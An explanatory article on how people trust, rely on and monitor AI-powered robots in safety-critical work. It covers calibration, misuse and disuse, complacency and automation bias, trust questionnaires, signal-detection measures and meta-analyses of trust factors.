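# How people trust, rely on and watch over AI-powered robots in safety-critical settings

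## What do trust, reliance and vigilance mean when the machine is a robot?

An AI-powered robot is a physical machine that senses, decides and acts using software trained at least partly on data. The term covers humanoids, robot arms, guide robots, automated vehicles and some weapons systems. People who work with these machines or ride in them have to judge when to let them act, when to check them and when to take over. Researchers first studied those judgments in people using aircraft autopilots and factory controls, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

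Suppose a robot arm in a brake-parts factory turns each casting in front of a camera and sorts it by whether its software finds a crack. A worker packs the good ones. In her first week, she chooses to look over every casting again herself. By the second month, she glances at one in twenty. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the robot act or following its advice, and hers has grown. Her behaviour alone doesn't show whether she trusts the robot more or merely has less time.

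*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one of the most widely used definitions of trust in this field, which is the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter. If a worker could see every crack in a brake part at a glance, she would not need to trust a robot to find them, and if a cracked part harmed nobody, she would have nothing at stake.

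Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, one step in a sequence they took from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. People form beliefs from experience and from what others report (the robot caught all four bad castings last week). Their attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs that includes feeling. It shapes an intention, here to stop rechecking, which leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's widely cited 1995 definition had instead made trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention, and some earlier writers had equated it with the act of exposing oneself to risk. Lee and See objected that defining trust as an intention or an act confuses its effects with those of workload or self-confidence, which also change what people do.

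The beliefs concern the machine's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Someone new to a machine has no record of its performance to judge. In an experiment that Muir and Moray published in 1996, operators of a simulated process plant began with high trust based only on reading a description of what the automation was for.

### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

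A driver may trust a car to park itself and still park by hand because that is quicker than starting the system. Lee and See list lack of time, the effort of engaging the automation and a heavy workload among the obstacles that can stop people from using automation they trust. Self-confidence also matters. Kantowitz and colleagues reported in 1997 that errors by a vehicle navigation aid, which was advisory software rather than a robot, reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a city they knew than among people driving in an unfamiliar one. People's stated preferences can also contradict their behavior. In work by Dzindolet and colleagues from 2002, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but rejected the automated aids more readily.

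The reverse case, reliance without trust, is more worrying where safety is at stake. The packer may suspect that the robot misses cracks but accept its decisions anyway, because the quota leaves no time to check. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot with staged faults made odd requests of participants. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to do what it asked, including things that damaged property or leaked information. Aroyo and colleagues count this among the evidence on overtrust. However, the ratings fit reliance without much trust at least as well, and participants may have complied out of politeness or because they assumed the experimenters wouldn't let anything serious happen.

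Reliance also comes in degrees. The packer who checks one casting in twenty relies on the robot more than she did in her first week, but less than a colleague who checks none. Automation with many modes allows finer degrees of reliance.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

How strongly a person trusts a robot is separate from whether that trust is warranted. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which belongs to the person, from trustworthiness, which is the extent to which the robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance in a given context.

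Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the robot can do. Suppose the inspection robot misses one crack in ten. A packer who expects about that many misses is well calibrated. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the robot's ability, as when she thinks it misses one in a thousand. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the robot's ability, as when she thinks it misses half. This example is simplified, because trust is an attitude and is not measured in the same units as an error rate. Researchers have to build the comparison from questionnaires and observed behaviour.

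Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in ability. An airport might use old guide robots that find the right gate 70 times in 100 and new ones that find it 99 times. A passenger who trusts the new robots only slightly more than the old ones has poor resolution, because a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in trust. That passenger's trust could be well calibrated for one model and badly wrong for the other.

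Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A humanoid may carry boxes well on a level floor but stumble on stairs. Someone whose trust has high functional specificity will walk in front of it along a corridor but stand clear when it climbs. Trust with high temporal specificity changes as conditions change. For example, a passenger in an automated car may trust it less when fog limits what its cameras can detect. Her trust would have low temporal specificity if it reflected only the car's record over the past year.

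There is some evidence that people can judge their trust in each part of a system separately. In experiments from 1992 and 1996 with simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. But those controllers were separate pieces of equipment, whereas a humanoid robot walks and grips with the same body and perhaps the same neural network. Its user therefore has less reason to assume that a failure in one function is irrelevant to the other.

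### Misuse and disuse

The usual terms for the behaviour that goes with badly calibrated trust, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost any benefit the controllers offered.

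False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore the rarity of what they want to detect. In an invented example from the brake factory, one casting in a thousand has a crack, and the robot flags 99% of cracked castings and, wrongly, 2% of sound ones. In 10,000 castings it will flag about 10 cracked ones and about 200 sound ones, so roughly one flag in 21 is genuine. A packer who learns to ignore the flags is right that most are false, but she will eventually pack a cracked brake part.

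Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, consisting of whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to treat either as simply the operator's failing.

People can also misuse automation in the same way for different reasons. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) distinguishes between failing to recognise that there is a choice between manual and automated control, misjudging how well each option would perform, and knowingly choosing the worse option. Better information about the robot could correct a misjudgment, but it would probably not change the behaviour of a packer who knows that the robot spots defects better than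 she does and rechecks every casting anyway because she would be blamed for a missed one.

### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare and unpredictable events, which is what supervising a reliable robot requires. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, trace the modern research to 1943, when the British Air Force investigated why its radar operators missed German submarines. They reserve the word for monitoring in which critical events are rare, as on a long empty highway, and use "sustained attention" for busier tasks such as driving through rush-hour traffic. They say researchers use the term loosely, but *The vigilance decrement* (2025), another review, finds little disagreement among those who study perception and performance, and uses the dictionary sense of being alertly watchful, especially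 to avoid danger. This dispute matters less for robots than a finding that *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (2021) recounts, that people miss rare targets more often than frequent ones, and more so the longer they watch. A supervisor of a more reliable robot therefore has fewer failures to catch but may be more likely to miss each one. This applies directly to takeovers in automated cars, when a person resumes control from the system.

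Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, and so missing some failures or catching them late. Neville Moray argued in 2003 that an operator who seldom looks at a reliable machine may be monitoring it as well as possible, given the time and effort that looking takes and how rarely the machine fails. Such an operator will still miss a failure occasionally, so a single miss doesn't show complacency without a standard for how often the operator should have looked.

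Complacency also differs from overtrust. Aroyo and colleagues describe overtrust as the more active of the two, because the person assumes the machine has an ability it doesn't have, whereas complacency is a lack of vigilance. An overworked packer can neglect her checks even if she has a low opinion of the robot.

Automation bias means following an automated system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. It is an error in the person's decision, whereas complacency is a failure to monitor the system closely enough. If oil has smeared the inspection camera's lens and the packer has not checked the camera for days, she is complacent, whether or not a bad casting has come through. If she sees a hairline crack but packs the part because the robot passed it, she has paid attention but shown automation bias.

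Complacency and automation bias overlap when the robot stays silent and the packer never looks, and researchers classify that case differently. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), which studied decision aids rather than robots, tied automation bias to incorrect advice and treated missing advice as complacency. A silent failure that counts as automation bias under the wider definition therefore counts as complacency under theirs, and anyone who compares rates between experiments has to check which definition each one uses. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, proposed a single account of both in terms of attention.

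### Why a robot may be harder to judge

Robots differ from software that only gives advice because they act physically, but autopilots and factory controllers also move heavy things. AI-powered robots differ from this older automation mainly in their learned software, and often in having a body or voice that resembles a person's. There are reasons to expect these features to make trust harder to calibrate, but they are arguments rather than experimental results.

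People can reconsider bad advice from software before it causes harm, but a robot's error may be a movement that leaves them no time to do so. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish epistemic trust, in the quality of a robot's information, from pragmatic trust, in its physical capabilities. The packer needs both, since the arm has to identify cracks correctly and stop before it hits her. A good record of identifying cracks is no evidence that the arm will stop in time. A robot's appearance is also poor evidence of its safety. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that even a robot that looks soft can strike with harmful force if it moves fast or stores elastic energy.

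A robot's physical action also affects what people can learn about it. Lee and See observed that people can watch how automation performs without relying on it when it only supplies information, but they must let automation that carries out actions act before they can see what it can do. A packer who ignores an advisory screen still sees whether it was right. If she switches the arm off, she gets no further evidence about it and can go on undertrusting it long after the fault is gone.

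The limits of learned software are hard to see from outside. An engineer can write down the rule that makes an old thermostat or conveyor stop, but nobody can give the packer a complete list of the castings that a trained vision model will get wrong. A robot's motion can also be ambiguous. Pagliarani and colleagues note that when a mobile robot hesitates, it may be cautious, yielding, replanning or failing, and the bystander has to guess which.

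A software update can also change the robot's error rate overnight, while the arm, bins and camera look the same. The packer spent her two months observing the old version, so she may overtrust the robot if the update made it worse and undertrust it if the update made it better. Unless someone tells her about the update, she has no reason to start checking again.

A robot's body and speech encourage anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to a machine. Lee and See wrote that automation has no intentions, but that people may attribute intentions to it as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. Pagliarani and colleagues remark that an approachable shape in domestic and humanoid robots can set expectations before the robot has done anything. Speech also allows a robot to take part in trust repair, which is what a robot or its makers do to restore trust after a failure,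 such as apologising, explaining or promising. A robot can apologise fluently even when nobody has fixed the fault.

A machine that seems like a colleague might change how responsible people feel. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but was in fact the same controller. Trust predicted delegation more strongly when they believed the partner was a machine. The experimenters suggested, as one possible explanation, that people feel ultimately responsible when they work with automation but share the responsibility when they work with a person. That would be a difference in responsibility attribution, the way people divide blame or credit for an outcome among the user, the robot, its maker and others. The experiment used only a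 simulated pump, so it cannot show whether people would respond to a talking humanoid as a machine or as a colleague.

A robot's body can also help people calibrate their trust. Lee and See quote a plant operator from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uneasy once computerisation separated him from those cues. A robot working in the same room restores some cues like these. The packer can hear a motor strain or see the gripper slip, which she couldn't do with a program that only sent her a verdict.

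## How can researchers tell whether trust matches what a robot can do?

Questionnaires and observed behaviour can indicate how much people trust a robot. To judge whether that trust matches what the robot can do, researchers also need separate evidence of how often it is right.

### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, usually called the Jian scale. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, built it from people's judgments about words. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first sorted a long list of words by whether they related to trust. Another 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people rated how similar 30 of the words were, two at a time. Only ten of them did this with automated systems in mind.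 The researchers grouped the words by similarity and wrote 12 statements from the groups, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), and researchers usually reverse the negative ones and average all 12.

The participants in these studies rated words, not the finished statements. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database at George Mason University could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements as items while developing the scale. They also noticed that the word groups behind the statements seem to match those for trust between people rather than trust in machines.

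Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites, because the words people rated closest to trust were the ones they rated furthest from distrust (the correlation was about −0.95). But people were rating words, and someone can both trust and distrust the same robot. A packer in a brake factory, for example, can be confident that a robot arm finds cracks and still be wary of standing next to it. Spain and colleagues found in 2008 that answers to Jian's scale fell into two groups, or factors, one for trust and one for distrust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) extended the test to chatbots and automated vehicles, which participants saw working either well or badly. In its published version, *To trust or distrust AI*, the answers of 1,485 people again fit two factors better than one. This is fairly good evidence against averaging all the answers into one trust score, although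 people sometimes answer negatively worded statements differently just because of the wording, which could also produce two factors.

The scale may also overstate people's trust in machines. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original version is skewed toward positive ratings. A score above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a machine, and even weaker evidence that they trust it too much.

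Comparisons between groups are better supported. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two experiments, each with 270 people, in which participants read a short story about an AI application, such as a self-driving car. Trust scores were much higher when the story described a system that performed well or acted with integrity, and the scores predicted whether people said they would use it. Participants didn't use the applications, so the experiments tested how scores relate to intentions, not to reliance. The same researchers developed a three-item version because stopping someone to answer 12 questions interrupts the task and may change how they work with the machine.

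Kristin Schaefer developed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) for robots in 2013. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully, malfunction or provide feedback. The full scale has 40 items and a shorter version has 14. Percentages are closer to what researchers need to check calibration, because they can compare an estimate that the robot malfunctions 5% of the time with a log of its malfunctions. But the full scale also includes qualities such as being friendly or lifelike, which have no correct percentage, so its average score can't be compared with the log.

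The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle introduced in 2018, separates trust in a robot's capacities from moral trust. Respondents rate how well words like "reliable", "capable", "sincere" and "ethical" describe the robot, and can mark a word as not applying to robots. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, similarly distinguish performance-based trust from relation-based trust. They point out that a nursing home might welcome a robot as a companion without letting it sort residents' pills. A single trust score would not show that difference. But researchers can't tell from a rating of 6 out of 7 for "reliable" how many failures the respondent expects.

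None of these questionnaires covers monitoring, which is often what matters for safety. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, wrote new items about how people prefer to divide their attention when they are busy. An older complacency questionnaire had mostly measured trust in particular technologies, with items such as whether respondents felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a teller. Among 475 online participants, those with more complacent attitudes to monitoring tended to check the automation less in imagined scenarios (a correlation of −0.42). The researchers acknowledged that recording actual monitoring, with techniques such as eye tracking, would give stronger evidence.

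### Behaviour, gaze and physiology

Law and Scheutz reviewed 33 experiments on trust in robots from 2018 and 2019 and found that behavioural measures were much rarer than questionnaires. They sorted the behavioural measures into four types: whether people follow a robot's advice, intervene in its task, choose to delegate a task to it, or change their own behaviour around it. In a 2019 maze experiment, for example, Christensen and colleagues measured how long people who could not see where they were going kept following a robot's directions. The participants followed until it became obvious that the robot was leading them in a circle.

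Researchers can measure trust in a robot that acts without asking by counting how often people intervene. In 2018, Chen and colleagues had people clear a table with a robot and counted how often participants removed an object themselves before the robot could. Fewer interventions indicated more trust. In Pedersen and colleagues' driving simulator study the same year, people who expected an electric shock if the automated car crashed took over more often, although the car drove no worse for them. They said they took over because they didn't trust the car. But the threat of a shock also gave them more to lose, so the number of takeovers reflected the stakes as well as any belief about the car's ability.

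Researchers can also count how often a person checks the robot's work, or time how long she takes to accept its decision. A packer who approves each casting within half a second probably hasn't inspected it. A slow approval is harder to interpret, because the packer may have been checking the casting, talking to a colleague or looking at an unusually difficult part.

Eye tracking shows where an operator looked. In studies that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. However, two attempts to eliminate complacency by moving that display to the centre of the screen failed. People can look at a display without attending to it, so eye tracking is better evidence that an operator did not check the display than that they did.

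In a few studies, researchers record brain activity, muscle activity or heartbeat. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, suggest that such signals could help when a person is too busy for a long questionnaire. But these signals are doubtful measures of trust unless the experiment rules out other causes. A person's heart can race because she distrusts the robot arm, has been lifting boxes or has a deadline. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to vary the robot's reliability while keeping effort and time pressure constant, and then check whether the signal still matched trust with new participants and tasks.

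### Why the robot's accuracy has to be known

To tell whether people trust a robot too much or too little, researchers need to know how often it is right, as well as how much people say they trust it and how often they follow it. Suppose visitors to a hospital rate their trust in a guide robot at 6.5 out of 7 and follow 95% of its directions. If the robot is right 99% of the time, they may trust it slightly too little. If it is right 60% of the time, they are following many wrong directions.

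Wischnewski and colleagues therefore included in their survey only studies that compared trust with what the system could do. They excluded studies that showed only that trust rose after an explanation, because no one could tell whether the increase was appropriate. Their search found more than 1,000 papers, of which 96 met all the conditions.

Most of these 96 papers compared the average trust of people who used a more reliable system with that of people who used a less reliable one. If the first group trusted more, the researchers concluded that trust was calibrated. But people might rate their trust in a poor robot at 5 and in a good one at 6 when the poor one deserves 2. Their trust rises and falls with the robot's ability, which Lee and See call resolution, but it is still too high for the poor robot. Correlations between trust and ability have a similar weakness, because someone can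 overreact to every change in reliability and still produce a high correlation.

Subtracting a robot's accuracy from a trust rating also doesn't show whether trust matches what the robot can do, because accuracy and trust ratings are in different units. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) adds that a robot's appearance can change the rating even when the robot is perfectly reliable.

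Researchers can also calculate the best possible behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. Jensen and colleagues asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could check themselves or hand to an automated aid. The experimenters could use the aid's accuracy and the rewards for speed and correctness to work out how many images a person should hand over. In one condition, handing over 18 counted as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. Wischnewski and colleagues found this kind of measure in 18 papers, and cautioned that people may hand over more images simply to save work.

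### One hundred recommendations

Even when the robot's accuracy is known, the total number of times a person relies on it can be misleading. In an invented example, an inspection robot makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, and 80 are right. Two people each follow 80 of the 100 recommendations. Rejecting a recommendation means choosing the opposite answer, so a person is correct when she follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

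| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Person B | 76 | 4 | 92 |
| Always follows | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Person A would have done better by following the robot every time. A might correctly believe that the robot is right 80% of the time and act on that belief by following 80% of its recommendations, without regard to which ones. Someone can therefore be well calibrated overall and still make poor decisions about individual recommendations.

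A follows 80% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones, while B follows 95% of the right ones and only 20% of the wrong ones. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a common measure that adds a person's agreement with correct predictions to their disagreement with incorrect ones. In the table, that sum would be 68 for A and 92 for B. Unlike the sum, the two separate rates show whether a person's mistakes come from accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice.

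Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to combine the rates without mixing up two different things. Treat a right recommendation as the signal and following it as saying yes. Call the share of right recommendations that a person follows *H*, and the share of wrong ones *F*. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, is

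*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A's two rates are equal, so A's sensitivity is 0. B's is 1.64 − (−0.84), or about 2.5. Bias, the general tendency to follow or reject whatever the robot recommends, is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where a negative value means a leaning toward following. It is −0.84 for A and −0.40 for B.

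A bias toward following a robot makes sense when the robot is usually right. Under the theory's standard assumptions, and if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a person with B's sensitivity does best with a bias of about −0.56. B is a little too reluctant to follow the robot, but correcting this would add less than one correct decision in 100.

In safety-critical work, the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Suppose that rejecting a right recommendation does one unit of harm and following a wrong one does ten. B's mistakes then do 44 units of harm and A's do 176. Always following the robot does 200 units, while never following it leads to 80 wrong decisions out of 100 but only 80 units of harm, which is less than A's total.

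The counts also don't show why B did so well. B may have recognised the situations in which the robot tends to fail, but someone who ignored the robot and was good at the task could get the same figures, because people can agree with a robot without relying on it. Some experimenters therefore record people's answers before the robot gives its advice, as in the threat-identification experiments, and count how often people switch. This isolates the robot's influence better, although committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they would at work.

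B's rate of following wrong advice is based on only 20 wrong recommendations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If the robot were right 99% of the time, an experimenter would need about 2,000 recommendations to observe 20 errors. Laboratory systems usually fail much more often. Wischnewski and colleagues mention experiments with reliabilities of 60% to 90%, and one in which reliability fell in steps from 100% to zero. This gives researchers enough errors to count, but people who see many errors may respond differently than they would to a single failure after months of good work.

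Separate reliance rates are also hard to apply to a machine that acts continuously. Someone in an automated car doesn't accept or reject each movement of the steering wheel. Wischnewski and colleagues note that a user who delegates a whole task has to accept or reject the entire system. Researchers can still record when people take over, but they must first decide when a takeover was needed.

### Stated trust, actual reliance and change over time

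Experiments that measure both trust and reliance sometimes find that they diverge. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of decision software. In one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), people's trust ratings fell after the software made errors, but their reliance fell less. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk lowered stated trust more than it changed reliance. A researcher who looked only at the ratings would have overestimated how much more careful people had become. Six studies of software are limited evidence about robots, but the divergence is consistent with older evidence that people sometimes comply with a robot they rate poorly.

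Many studies could not have detected such a gap. Only about 26% of the studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed used behavioural measures of appropriate trust, and nearly 20% combined behaviour with self-report. Participants also had little to lose. Of the experiments with users, 78% included some risk, but mostly of losing points or bonus pay. Only one used a task that was itself dangerous, taking apart traction batteries for recycling. About two-thirds of the studies recruited people without expertise in the task. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed, and often could not tell what kind of software ran the system because the papers just called it automated.

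Mehrotra and colleagues found that 63% of studies measured trust more than once, and some driving experiments tracked it continuously through the driver's behaviour. Repeated measurement helps because a single rating at the end can give too much weight to whatever happened last. But to track whether trust is calibrated, researchers also need to know the robot's ability at each point.

None of the six studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed used a formal calibration analysis of the kind that meteorologists apply to weather forecasts. To do one, a researcher could ask the packer before each casting how likely the robot was to be right. He would then take all the occasions on which she said 90%, see whether the robot was right about nine times in ten, and do the same for her other estimates. Repeating this every month and after each software update would show whether her estimates stayed accurate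 as the robot changed. The researcher would also have to record her checks to see whether she acted on those estimates.

### Is calibration the right target?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply trust calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm coming. A software tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. She follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust matched the tool's accuracy, but that match is a poor measure of whether she decided well. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

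Their argument depends on a distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the possible states and outcomes are known, and the probabilities are known or can be found out. In a large-world problem, people can't list everything that might happen and may still be working out what they want. Calibration requires a correct answer to judge the machine against, and Benk and Sokol say that most large-world decisions have no knowable correct answer. It also assumes that the standard of judgment stays the same, although working with an AI system may change a person's goals. Finally, it reduces the decision to whether to trust the machine, which they describe as only one strategy for coping with uncertainty. Others include following a rule or proceeding in small steps.

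The paper is a conceptual argument about decision software and reports no experiment. It accepts that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and much of what people need from robots in dangerous settings is well defined, such as detecting a crack in a casting or stopping an arm before it reaches the packer's hand. If the packer misjudges whether the arm will stop, she may be injured however carefully she has thought about her wider goals. Even in a large-world problem, a person who considers delegating some part of it to a robot needs to know how well the robot does that part. Calibration is not enough for a good decision in that case, but it is still necessary for choosing sensibly between the robot and the alternatives.

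In 2024, Guo and colleagues tried to improve the mathematical definition of calibration using statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol reply that this definition works only once people have settled how to weigh the harms and what the best possible decision is. The example of 100 recommendations above has the same limitation, because person A's harm depends on an invented ratio of ten to one.

For some robots, nobody has settled how bad each kind of mistake is. An automated car that brakes hard for a shape in the road may save a pedestrian, but if the shape is only a plastic bag, the car behind may hit it for no reason. How often the car should brake depends on how much weight is given to the safety of the person in front and of the people in the car behind. Researchers have to settle that before they can say whether a passenger who lets the car brake, or one who overrides it, trusts it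 too much or too little.

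## What makes people trust one robot more than another?

To find out what causes trust, researchers usually change one thing about a robot, such as its error rate, face or tone of voice, and compare how much people trust each version. Some have statistically combined the results of many studies in meta-analyses. Researchers have looked for causes in the robot's performance, its appearance and social behaviour, the person using it, and the situation.

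### The size of the effects

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, made one of the first attempts to measure how strongly different factors affect trust in robots. They collected 29 papers from 1996 to 2010. Ten papers provided 69 correlations between trust and another factor, and 11 provided 47 experimental comparisons. They excluded studies of decision aids but included studies in which people met the robot only in a virtual setting. Several of the papers concern social or domestic robots, such as a health coach for older adults, so the results apply only loosely to dangerous work.

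| Factor | Correlation with trust, *r* (95% interval) | Studies | Experimental effect on trust, *d* (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | +0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 10 | +0.71 (0.53 to 0.89) | 11 |
| Robot | +0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8 | +0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) | 8 |
| Robot's performance | +0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | +0.71 | 2 |
| Robot's attributes | +0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | +0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8 |
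| Person | +0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Environment | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | +0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) | 5 |

Performance includes reliability and false alarms. Attributes include the robot's personality, its humanlike features and how close it is to the person. The environment covers the task and the team.

A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other. An *r* of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in trust. The other measure, *d*, is the gap between two groups' average trust divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of ratings within a group. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, a *d* of 0.71 is a gap of about 0.7 points. If the ratings are also bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the higher-trust group would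 give a higher rating than one from the other group about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The overall figures average very different factors, so they show how much trust tended to change in these studies, not how strong any single cause is.

These effect sizes measure how much people trust a robot, not how well their trust is calibrated to its ability. Suppose a factory gives the same friendly voice to two inspection arms, one that misses 1% of cracked castings and one that misses 30%, and the voice raises trust in both by the same amount, giving the same *d*. Calibration improves if the packers had trusted the good arm too little, but worsens if they already trusted the bad arm too much. An effect of performance on trust is more reassuring, because trust then at least follows ability.

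Hancock and colleagues noted that nearly all their data came from people's own ratings, taken once after an interaction, and they called for research comparing people's perceptions with what robots can actually do. They also suggested that designers could correct badly calibrated trust by changing the robot. Such changes can shift trust, but the effect sizes don't measure whether the resulting trust matches the robot's abilities.

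### Performance

Hancock and colleagues concluded that performance influences trust more than any other factor they examined. This is sensible and probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion's fame suggests. The experimental estimate comes from only two studies, with effects of 0.71 and 0.74. The correlational estimate comes from five studies whose results varied widely. Based on the paper's own variance figures, the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.66, which is very large for a quantity that can't exceed 1. The interval of 0.25 to 0.43 doesn't reflect that variation, and a rough interval that did would run from about −0.2 to 0.9.

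For *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) searched for studies from January 2011 to June 2020 and took 36 effect sizes from the 21 that had enough data. They sorted these by what made the participant vulnerable: depending on a robot of uncertain competence, giving it personal information, risking money in a game with it, or being close to a large, heavy machine. The average effect was largest in the first group, and they advised developers to concentrate on performance.

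However, the four groups did not differ reliably from one another (*p* = 0.53), even though the first group's average was 0.49 and clearly above zero, while the others' averages were between 0.13 and 0.27 and could have been zero. The first group's label is also misleading here. People in its studies depended on the robot's performance, but many of the experimenters varied the robot's voice, gaze or conversation rather than how well it worked, so the studies are better evidence about social behaviour than about reliability.

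McKenna and colleagues also inferred that people find it hard to trust large, heavy robots, which would matter a great deal in a factory. Their estimate for these robots is based on the three effects left after they removed outliers. The experiments behind those effects varied an element of surprise, how the robot planned its path, and whether it carried food, but none compared a large robot with a small one.

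This meta-analysis mainly changed how large and how consistent the effects are expected to be. Its overall estimate was 0.36, about half the 2011 figure, using Hedges' *g*, a measure similar to *d*. Different manipulations and selection rules could explain some of the gap. The prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.74 to 1.45, so a feature added to raise trust could lower it. Without four extreme results, the interval narrowed to −0.12 to 0.78, although McKenna and colleagues acknowledged that removing such results is controversial. They had somewhat better measures than the 2011 team, since 12 of the 21 studies recorded behaviour as well as, or instead of, questionnaire answers.

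### Humanlike appearance and social behaviour

According to Onnasch (2022), in *Effects of Anthropomorphism on Trust and Behavior in work-related HRI*, designers give robots faces, voices and gestures to trigger social scripts, the routines people already use with each other. Without any training, someone who sees a robot turn its head towards a door may expect it to go that way.

In the 2011 figures, experiments found a stronger link between trust and a robot's attributes, which include humanlike features, than correlational studies did. With two groups of equal size, the experiments' *d* of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, but the correlational studies found 0.03. For performance, the two kinds of study agree almost exactly, since a *d* of 0.71 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.33. One possible reason for the gap on attributes is that experimenters choose sharply contrasting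 designs, while differences in how people perceive a single robot are smaller. The pooled attributes also include largely unrelated things, such as a robot's distance from a person and whether it has a face.

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) examined the effects of humanlike design. According to a notice carried by the science news service idw, effects found in one field of use can't be assumed to hold in another.

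The idea of social scripts helps to explain why. Care home residents want conversation from a companion robot, among other things, so a script for chatting with a visitor suits the job. A packer next to a robot arm needs to know where the arm will move and whether it has detected the crack. Eyes on a screen that always look towards the next bin would help her keep her hands clear. She would learn nothing useful from a painted smile. Eyes that looked one way while the arm moved the other would be worse than no eyes. Humanlike features can also distract her, which a trust rating doesn't measure.

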